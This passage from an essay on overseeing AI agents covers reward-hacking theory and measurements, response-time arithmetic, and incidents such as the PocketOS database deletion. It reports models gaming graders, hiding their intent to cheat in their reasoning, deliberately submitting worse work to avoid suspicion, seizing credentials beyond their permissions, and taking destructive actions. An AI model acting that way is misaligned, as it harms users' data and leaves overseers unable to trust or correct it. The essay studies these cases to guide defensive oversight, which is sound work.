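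Suppose the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the system gradually moves attention towards the two things it measures.

| | At the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity and well-being (each) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Proxy** (first two added) | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| **True value** (all four added) | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

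The proxy rises throughout. True value also rises at first, because the platform was short of revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy lowers true value, and the designers end up worse off than when they started, although they cannot see this in their figures.

The general theorem rests on several assumptions. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This usually follows from diminishing returns, where the first hour of a good thing is worth more than the tenth. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, a system that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below where it began. If the omitted attribute can fall without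 limit, the possible loss is unlimited too. The result holds whichever attributes the designers include and whatever optimisation method they use.

The assumption about the floor is the one to check in practice. If omitting an attribute can at worst make a newsletter dull, the loss is small. The theorem also concerns the long run and doesn't specify when optimisation starts to make things worse, so a system that stops early enough may do only good.

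Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that people can keep gaining if they keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works only if the system never sacrifices an omitted attribute except to gain something it measures. Without that condition, the safest plan in their model is to switch the system off at once. The system must also change the world slowly enough. If it moves at a speed of at most $\varepsilon$ and a person steps in every $\delta$ units of time, it can move at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between checks, and that distance must stay inside the region where the current proxy still agrees with what people want. A system that moves twice as fast therefore needs checks twice as often, or a better proxy.

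The boat race harmed nobody, and designers can usually patch an objective once they have seen how it fails. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when patching stops being enough, for objectives that score only the outcome. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks, but they could not list all the others. An agent acting at random would be harmless here, because even getting a software change accepted takes skill.

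Their main theorem puts a minimum on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\times D.$$

Here $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, and $D$ grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The designers have to describe enough acceptable outcomes that the agent can reach at least one.

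Whether this is alarming depends on the numbers. If $p$ is one in a million and $D$ is 2 bits, the minimum is 2 million bits, or about 250 kilobytes, and any modern training set is far larger. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they think specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the requirement is still enormous. Anyone who thinks AI models already generalise well from examples of what people value will find this the least convincing step in the argument.

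### Measuring the turn

Gao and colleagues measured how the true result changes as optimisation pressure rises. They needed a scale for pressure, and used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a system's behaviour has moved from where it started. If the original system gives answer $x$ with probability $Q(x)$ and the optimised one gives it with probability $P(x)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

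The divergence is zero if the original and optimised systems behave identically. If the original chose evenly between two answers and the optimised system always gives the first, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It becomes large when the optimised system often gives answers that the original almost never gave.

Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers replaced human judges with a large *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Finally, they optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

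The simplest method they tried was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ standing for the square root of the divergence, the true gain followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The number $a$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's faults catch up. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has vanished at twice that distance. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$:

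| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

At $d = 12$ the result is 2.4 worse than with no optimisation. These values of $a$ and $b$ were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers to a single question to reach $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues tried at most 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using no more than 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of the larger experiment, which is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards.

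For reinforcement learning the best fit had a logarithm in it:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at about 1.4 when $d$ is 2.7 and falls to zero when $d$ is 7.4. The formula fails very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning diverges much further than the other method for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one may not be safe for the other.

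Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality began to decline later in optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model, but have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the logarithmic formula fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length, the best-known fault, did not stop the decline in these methods and may have made it worse.

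Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

Optimisation pressure beyond $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, adds no gain and risks a decline. To double the useful pressure, a developer must square the number of comparisons, which increases the gain by only about 40%. The researchers tested this with a much larger gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern held even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. On their smallest models, $\log M$ fitted the gain almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and both fitted better than any rule in which the gain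 grows in proportion to the data.

Both studies used an AI model in place of human raters, so their curves leave out cases in which people prefer an answer that only looks right. Proxies used in practice may therefore turn bad sooner.

### Stopping early and staying close

If quality rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop optimising before it falls. Karwowski and colleagues looked for a rule that guarantees this, using small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies and is not an estimate of how often this happens in industry.

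They explain this geometrically, treating every possible *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, as a point inside a many-sided solid. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true goal's direction, the true reward rises too. When the point hits a face of the solid, it can go no further that way and slides along the face, which may take it away from the true goal.

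The stopping rule's only input is the largest angle $\theta$ that could separate the proxy from the true goal. Training should stop once the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum possible rate. If the angle could be as large as 30 degrees, training should stop when progress slows to half the maximum rate. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any goal within the angle could suffer. If the chosen angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule suits cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

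Developers more often keep the system close to a policy they trust, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system has moved from that policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping training early, because the true result depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without a penalty. They cautioned that other training settings might give different results.

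Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely. Whether it does depends on the *tail* of the proxy's errors, meaning how often extreme errors occur. Extreme values are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, whereas in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of wealth, they are uncommon but enormous.

Suppose an ordinary answer has a $1/t^2$ chance of getting a mistaken score above $t$. A score above a million then occurs once in a trillion answers. If the optimised system produces such an answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10 (a million divided by 100,000), but its answers are no better. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, so the penalty is tiny. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 50.

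The theorem shows that such policies exist and score well, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty brings ever better results. They checked two public reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. The best input they found by deliberate search was also so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 and barely raise the score. But in practice, errors are probably related to quality, and heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. Developers can rule out this particular failure by capping the score.

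A cap on the score does not stop ordinary cheating, because an agent that passes a software test by special-casing the expected answers gets no more than full marks. A KL budget, which limits how far training can move the policy from the original model, may not stop it either. If the original model was already inclined to cheat occasionally, making it a habit moves the policy only a little. Gao and colleagues noted that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly within a small KL budget. Side-effect penalties limit the system in other ways, as do quantilisers, which pick at random from a trusted policy's better options.

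Renewing the proxy looks more promising in theory. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers split training into $k$ rounds and gathered fresh comparisons before each. This adds a term, $b\,d\log k$, to their formula. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, training that had lost all its benefit at a distance of 7.4 would yield a gain of 2.6 if split into two rounds. They assumed that each round starts with an equally good reward model and that the distances add up. The result agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep changing the proxy. Both approaches require people to keep judging.

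### Reward hacking in current models

The models behind these curves had no information about how researchers scored them. Today's models can often infer how they are scored, and some use that information, as OpenAI agents did when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 to fool a scorer.

Models that learn to cheat in training can also misbehave in situations unlike the training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack, and Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on open reward hacking causes this wider misbehaviour. A partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedience. Some unwanted habits can still remain.

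Højmark and colleagues found that late versions of o3 broke a promise when they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Their study was about a broader tendency they call *reward-seeking*, in which a model forms a belief about what its grader rewards and acts on it. A model can reward hack without reward-seeking, for instance if it has only picked up the habit of skipping difficult tests.

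To measure the tendency without moral overtones, they again gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs, this time about which of two equivalent coding styles the grader prefers and which users or company leaders prefer. The *grader gap* is the difference between the copies in how often they use a given style. Across 14 coding tests, this gap grew during o3's training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed little. The training therefore made the model more responsive to its grader specifically, not to authority in general.

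*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a check of the method on two models that the research group Redwood Research had separately trained to reward hack. The average grader gap was 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the model based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that reward hacking was less deeply ingrained in that model.

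An essay called *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of why training might produce reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If a developer spreads a fixed amount of training over 100 tasks instead of one, a trick that works in only one task gets a hundredth of the reinforcement. Reward-seeking still gets all of it, because it earns reward in every task. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the tasks are varied enough. The essay offers this only as a hypothesis about real training.

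This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the usual fix for narrower faults. An agent that has learned to run to the right will stop doing so if developers move the coin around during training. But a model that has learned to seek high scores from its grader will pass every new task developers add, as long as the grader rewards what they want. The prediction still needs testing on full-scale models. The o3 results show that reward-seeking rose during training, but not that variety caused the rise.

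Penalising visible cheating can backfire too. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that was trained on coding tasks and penalised when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention. Its written reasoning had been a useful measure of what it was doing, and the penalty turned that measure into a target. The researchers advise developers against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning.

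Even untouched reasoning is an incomplete guide to a model's behaviour. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%.

### Testing a measure before relying on it

An overseer doesn't know $a$, $b$ or $\theta$ for her system in advance, but she can look for the turning point directly. She needs a second judge whose verdicts are not used in the optimisation, such as a colleague who knows the work. She then runs the system at several levels of pressure, scores a sample from each level with both the measure and the second judge, and stops at the level where the two sets of scores start to diverge.

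Someone who trains a model can compare versions saved at different stages. Someone who rents an agent can vary how many attempts it makes, or how much time or money it may spend. Telling an agent to keep trying until the tests pass is a kind of best-of-n sampling, with $n$ as large as the agent needs. These trials should use copies of the data, because their purpose is to find the level of optimisation at which things go wrong.

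Suppose a company has an AI model draft several replies to each complaint and sends the one with the highest predicted customer rating. Before using the system, the company asks experienced staff to judge 200 replies for each number of drafts. The figures are invented and show the improvement over a single draft.

| Drafts per complaint | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | +0.9 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
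| Staff judgement | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The company should stop at 16 drafts. Going by the predicted rating alone, it would have chosen 256. If the quality of replies has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two levels has a standard error of 0.1, so the final drop is only just distinguishable from chance. The exact peak matters little, though, and when the evidence is unclear, it is better to stop early. In the formula for best-of-n sampling, stopping at half the ideal distance keeps three quarters of the gain, while going to twice the ideal distance loses all of it.

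An average over 200 replies would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 replies, like the one in the heavy-tailed example. The staff should therefore also read the highest-scoring outputs, because the proxy's largest mistakes are concentrated there. They should also judge some fresh cases each time, because if the company keeps adjusting the system until its staff approve, their approval becomes the new proxy.

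A capable model may also try to satisfy the second judge. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Comparing scores would probably not have revealed this. It is safer for the judge to examine the system's actions and access records at times the system cannot predict.

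The result holds only for the range of pressure tested. Gao and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that some systems changed their behaviour abruptly as they became more capable, so a smooth curve up to 64 drafts doesn't guarantee a smooth curve up to 1,000. The company should repeat the comparison whenever it switches to a new model or gives the old one a larger budget.

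## Working out how much time there is to react

Neither a careful instruction nor a tested measure rules out a wrong action, so somebody has to be ready to step in. Whether that person can be in time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose harm grows at a steady rate $r$ from the first wrong action until it reaches a ceiling $H$, when nothing is left to damage. If $T$ is the response time (to notice, decide and stop), the loss is

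$$L=\min(H,\;rT).$$

If a company's agent starts sending wrong invoices to its 60,000 customers at 100 a minute, the damage is complete after ten hours. This is $H/r$, the total possible harm divided by the rate of harm. If staff normally take 16 hours to stop such an error, cutting that to 12 would spare nobody, whereas cutting it to one hour would spare 54,000 customers. Faster reactions make no difference until the response time falls below $H/r$, after which each minute saved spares another 100 customers.

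The overseer can also work backwards from an acceptable loss. If the company could accept 500 wrong invoices, it has five minutes to respond.

Multiplying the number of actions a minute in the agent's logs by the most damage one action can do gives a usable estimate of $r$. The ceiling depends on what the agent can reach, such as the balance of an account or the records in a database. Harm rarely grows at a steady rate, so it is safer to use the highest plausible rate.

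### Measuring the response time in a drill

Most organisations can only guess their response time until they run a drill. In the invoice example, the person running the drill has a copy of the agent send wrong invoices to addresses the company owns, and does not warn the staff on duty. She records when the first wrong invoice goes out, when somebody notices a problem, when somebody orders a stop, and when the last wrong invoice goes out. The intervals between these times are the three parts of the response time.

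The time it takes to notice a problem depends on who checks and how often. If the only check is a report that somebody reads on Monday mornings, it can take up to a week. InfoQ (2026) makes a similar point about cloud computing bills: alerts on individual actions work when the action happens, but controls based on a budget work only "at invoice time".

Deciding includes working out what the agent is doing, judging whether that is wrong, and finding someone with the authority to stop it. Stopping time runs until the last harmful action takes effect, which may be well after someone presses the stop button. When Summer Yue's agent was deleting her emails, her stopping time included the time it took her to run to her computer.

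Two drills might produce these invented results:

| | Tuesday afternoon | Saturday night |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 6 minutes | 7 hours 10 minutes |
| Decide | 14 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Stop | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| **Response time** | 22 minutes | 7 hours 37 minutes |
| **Wrong invoices** | 2,200 | 45,700 |

A better stop button would save at most 200 invoices on either occasion, while an alarm that woke somebody on Saturday night could save about 43,000.

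The overseer should plan around the slowest response times in drills rather than the average. Even after ten drills, the next response has a one in eleven chance of being slower than all of them, assuming that a real emergency resembles the drills.

### How fast people take over from a machine

Psychologists have measured something similar in drivers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies in which people had to take back control of an automated car after a warning or an event on the road. The studies gave 520 average take-over times from 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must vary more than this, because each figure is an average over a group. The slowest average came from an experiment with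 a 60-second countdown, and drivers tend to take longer when they have more time.

Several of the findings apply to drills. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could see the request coming, so a drill that staff expect or have just rehearsed will make them look faster than they would be in a real incident. Holding a phone or similar device slowed drivers by 1.33 seconds. Some drivers never reacted at all, and the averages look too good because the studies left them out. In an office drill, a person who never responds is the most important result. Zhang and colleagues also warn that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data can't show how much time is safe.

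Nearly all the studies used simulators, but the bigger problem in applying them to AI agents is that a driver's task is much easier than supervising an agent. A driver usually gets an alarm, can see the road and needs only to brake or steer. Much of the driver's delay is also physical. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and understand the warning.

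Someone overseeing an agent may need hours to understand the situation, even if pressing the button takes only a second. Often there is no alarm, and the evidence is scattered through a long record of actions that mostly look alike. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package contained nearly 1,900 actions. Reading them at ten seconds each would take more than five hours, and the model's mistaken commentary would have misled the reader. Take-over times for cars are best treated as a lower limit, since few people overseeing an agent will react nearly that fast.

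### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments.

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. He wrote that the agent was doing routine work in a test version of the software when a login credential failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent one command, which took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. The volume held the live data and, by Crane's account, the backups too. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

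Ten minutes is a quick reaction for a person, but it was nearly 70 times too long, and even one minute would have been too long. A single command brought the data loss to its maximum before anyone had a reason to look.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a key on the user's machine, that the key gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's system carried out the deletion at once with no way to undo it. The nine-second figure comes from Crane. The two accounts differ on the backups, which Abdelwahab says only looked unavailable. Railway also kept separate offsite copies for disaster recovery. Crane put most of the blame on Railway and Cursor, but PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes him admitting that PocketOS's own mistake was "having a production key on our computer".

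The length of the outage is less clear. Farrant, in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, says it lasted more than 30 hours, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited to learn whether Railway could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup with large gaps, and he had spent Saturday helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

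On Monday, April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Railway confirmed the restoration by email to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the recovery "apparently" complete. PC Gamer describes the recovered data as a more recent backup, which would lack anything customers entered after it was made. All these accounts rely on statements from Railway and Crane, so full recovery is likely but not independently confirmed. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss", which describes the situation that weekend better than the final outcome.

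The deletion was technically reversible, but PocketOS could not have counted on that. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, that a deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. An overseer has to judge whether an action is reversible by what she can count on when she allows it. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to such deletions.

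Speed did matter for the outage, because the harm grew by the hour. If Railway had restored the data on Friday evening, the rental firms would have had their bookings when customers arrived on Saturday morning. A single incident can cause one harm that is complete at once and another that a quick response can still limit.

### The runaway accounting agent

An accounting agent at a global financial services company did its damage through many small actions, so there was time to stop it. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy.

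The agent's job was to sort out anomalies in the company's ledger. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and no attacker was involved.

Spending $50,000 in under an hour averages at least $833 a minute. At that rate, a $500 spending ceiling would have halted the agent within about 36 seconds. If the spending began slowly and then sped up, the ceiling would have taken longer to trigger, but the loss would still have been about $500. The advantage of limiting the amount of harm is that nobody has to predict how fast it will come.

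A person would have had the same 36 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and stop the agent. Even a very good response time of ten minutes would have let the agent spend more than $8,000.

A person can save time by stopping the agent first and investigating later. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to find out whether an alarm is real. If it is, waiting costs about $16,700. Even if only one alarm in ten is real, waiting costs about $1,670 per alarm on average, so stopping at once is better if a needless stop wastes only $200 of work. The calculation changes when stopping is itself dangerous.

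A spending cap also takes time to respond, because the system has to count the money before it can act on the total. If the meter runs ten minutes late, the accounting agent could exceed its cap by $8,330. Morales reported that a Google Cloud customer received an $18,000 bill despite a $1,400 spending cap. An attacker with a forgotten key caused that bill, but a cap that fails to stop an attacker will probably also fail to stop a faulty agent.

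The $500 ceiling also limits only spending. The accounting agent could write directly to billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. At an average price of about $3.30 a call, $500 would still have paid for about 150 calls, any of which could have caused similar disruption.

### Three classes of harm

Harm can also be too slow to attract attention. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed project that used a Claude model to match information about authors with product listings. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) reports that the company didn't notice the overrun for five months. Constantin's *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (2026) reports from internal figures that the project went 860% over budget, or about $1.6 million.

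Spread evenly over five months, that is about $7 a minute, less than a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, but the total cost was more than 30 times as high. A weekly comparison of spending with the budget would have been fast enough, revealing the problem after about $75,000 of overspending.

These cases suggest three classes of harm, which need different kinds of oversight.

| Class of harm | Example | Oversight that can work | Oversight that comes too late or misses it |
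|---|---|---|---|
| Single irreversible action | The PocketOS deletion | Removing the agent's power to do it, or requiring a person's approval beforehand | Watching the agent, however closely |
| Fast accumulating harm | The accounting agent | An automatic stop, with people setting the limit beforehand and deciding whether to restart | A person watching a screen |
| Slow harm that nobody notices | Amazon's overspending | Regular review by a named person who checks results against expectations | Alarms set for sudden changes |

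To place a task in the table, the overseer can start with the worst thing a single action could do. If that would be intolerable and nobody can reliably undo it, the control has to come before the action. Otherwise, she can multiply the rate of harm by the slowest response time from her drills. If that is more harm than she can accept, she needs an automatic stop, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading in a crash. If it is acceptable only because she has assumed somebody will notice, she should find out who that is and when they will next check.

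As with the office manager's shared drive, the class depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. Many small irreversible actions can also add up to fast-accumulating harm, as when Yue's agent went through her inbox. An automatic stop could have saved most of her emails, though not the first few.

Approval and automatic stops also have drawbacks, and applying both to everything would be wasteful. An agent that only drafts letters that someone reads before sending may need neither.

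### Many copies at once

Running several copies of an agent multiplies the rate of harm. If $n$ copies make the same mistake, the loss is

$$L=\min(H,\;n\,r\,T),$$

and the time available for a response shrinks by a factor of $n$. Copies that work on one shared database have a common ceiling and simply reach it sooner. If each copy has its own customers or its own budget, the ceiling rises with their number too.

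Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, since they share their training and often their instructions. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, mistook the same real company for part of an exercise in four separate runs. Adding copies therefore doesn't average out errors the way adding independent people might.

Running more copies of an agent can also move a harm from one class to another. Suppose a customer service agent gives one unjustified $20 refund an hour. A weekly review would catch this after the shop had lost at most $3,360, which a large shop could afford. With 500 copies making the same mistake, the shop would lose $10,000 an hour, or $1.68 million between reviews, so it would need an automatic stop.

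Spending limits for each copy of an agent can fail to control total spending. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that in July 2026 an OpenAI coding agent turned one request into 826 parallel tasks, which cost an estimated $78,000 before anyone noticed. The account needs corroboration, but if the figures are right, the average task cost about $94. A $500 limit on each task would probably have stopped few of them and would have allowed up to $413,000 in total spending.

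The simple model no longer holds when copies can start further copies. Suppose a task starts with one copy, each copy costs $1 a minute, and the number of copies doubles every five minutes. The total is $315 after half an hour and $20,475 after an hour, so taking twice as long to respond makes the loss 65 times larger. With a cap of 20 copies, the hour would cost at most $1,200, even if nobody was watching.

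## Limiting what the system can do before it starts

If a single command can do all the damage, the protection has to be in place before the agent starts. The usual measures come from computer administration and are older than AI agents. Some take a power away from the agent, while others slow the agent's use of it or make the result easier to undo.

### Keys and separate systems

A *credential* is a key or password that a program uses to access a service, and a narrow credential allows only what the task needs. The PocketOS agent used a very broad key. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Crane complained of Railway keys with "blanket permissions", and that Railway's spokeswoman, Sarah Bedell, said the customer's AI had a key with full permissions. They disagree only about who should have restricted the key.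 The command would have failed if the key had worked only on the test system.

Narrow credentials also limit the damage from careless work. When asked to end one evaluation, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took down every user's evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes the case in its summary of the model's *system card*, the developer's report on how it tested the model. If the model's account had been able to stop only that one evaluation, the other users would not have been affected.

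Limiting an agent's permissions takes setup time and interrupts work. Somebody has to find out which permissions a task needs, usually by starting with too few and adding those the agent turns out to lack. An agent that lacks a permission may also look for another credential, as the one at PocketOS did when its own failed. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials for messaging and source-code services. An overseer who restricts the agent's own credential therefore also has to remove any others left on the machine. Credentials that expire after a day reduce the harm from any she misses.

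Separating test and live systems lets an agent make its mistakes on copies. The separation has to include accounts and keys, because labelling a system "test" does not prevent an agent from changing the live one. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the test system. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but separate accounts would have made that guess correct.

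Alexey Grigorev, who founded the course provider DataTalks.Club, built a new website on the same infrastructure as his live course platform. According to Chandler, Grigorev's Claude Code agent deleted the platform's whole database while trying to remove duplicates that the agent had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the database within 24 hours, after Grigorev upgraded his support plan.

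A separate test system costs money, its data goes out of date, and someone has to transfer finished work to the live system. The isolation fails if somebody leaves a connection open. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers. The overseer can check for open connections by trying to reach the live system and the internet from inside the test system. To isolate its Astra model, OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

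### Ceilings on speed

A spending ceiling limits the total loss, while a rate ceiling gives people time. If people need time $T$ to respond and can accept a loss $L$, the agent should do harm no faster than

$$r_{\max}=\frac{L}{T}.$$

The company that could accept 500 wrong invoices took 7 hours and 37 minutes to respond on a Saturday night, so its agent should send about one invoice a minute at such times. At that speed, billing all 60,000 customers would take six weeks. On a weekday afternoon, when staff responded in 22 minutes, the agent could send 22 invoices a minute and finish in about six working days. Adjusting the limit to the staff rota therefore recovers most of the lost speed.

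A rate ceiling should limit the total number of records deleted, amount of money moved or number of people contacted by all copies of the agent. Limiting only the number of commands can fail, because a single command can do great damage. The PocketOS deletion was one command, so a limit of one command a minute would have allowed it.

### Backups and the Swedish television season

A backup helps only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup. Backups take up storage, and restoring one loses everything added since it was made. A backup also can't unsend an email or make a published secret private again. Backups probably fail most often because nobody has tried restoring from them.

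In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's report that hundreds of days of work were lost. The story spread as another case of an agent out of control.

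The broadcaster, TV4, disputed it almost at once. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a "human factor" and said no AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this wording did not rule out AI altogether. Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement, so the incident is not evidence about AI agents.

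Lindqvist called the failed backup the big problem. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from November 22 to 2027. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

Grigorev's precautions after his own loss fit this view. He made more backups in more places, began checking daily that he could restore them, and switched on deletion protection. According to Chandler, none of these measures changed the agent.

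### A waiting period before deletion

Under *delayed deletion*, a service hides the data at once but destroys it only after a set period, during which the owner can get it back. Railway already did this when customers deleted something through its website or command-line tool. Bedell told Chandler that the PocketOS agent had called an older interface without the delay. Railway's new 48-hour delay covers that interface too. Bedell said the company was also working with Crane on other platform improvements already in development before the incident.

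As in this case, this protection usually fails because one route lacks it. An agent that tries many routes is more likely to find that one than a person clicking through a website. Overwriting is another gap, because replacing a file's contents does not count as deleting the file.

The wait must also be longer than people take to notice that data is missing. Crane noticed within minutes, so Railway's 48 hours would have been plenty for him. In the office with the full shared drive, people took about three days to miss a file, so a 48-hour wait would have ended a day too early. A longer wait uses more storage and can conflict with a promise to erase somebody's personal data quickly. The delay also preserves only the data and does not prevent an outage in the meantime.

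### Penalties for side effects

All these measures require somebody to know beforehand what needs protecting. Researchers have looked for ways to build a more general caution into the objective, so that an agent would avoid damage nobody had listed.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

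$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

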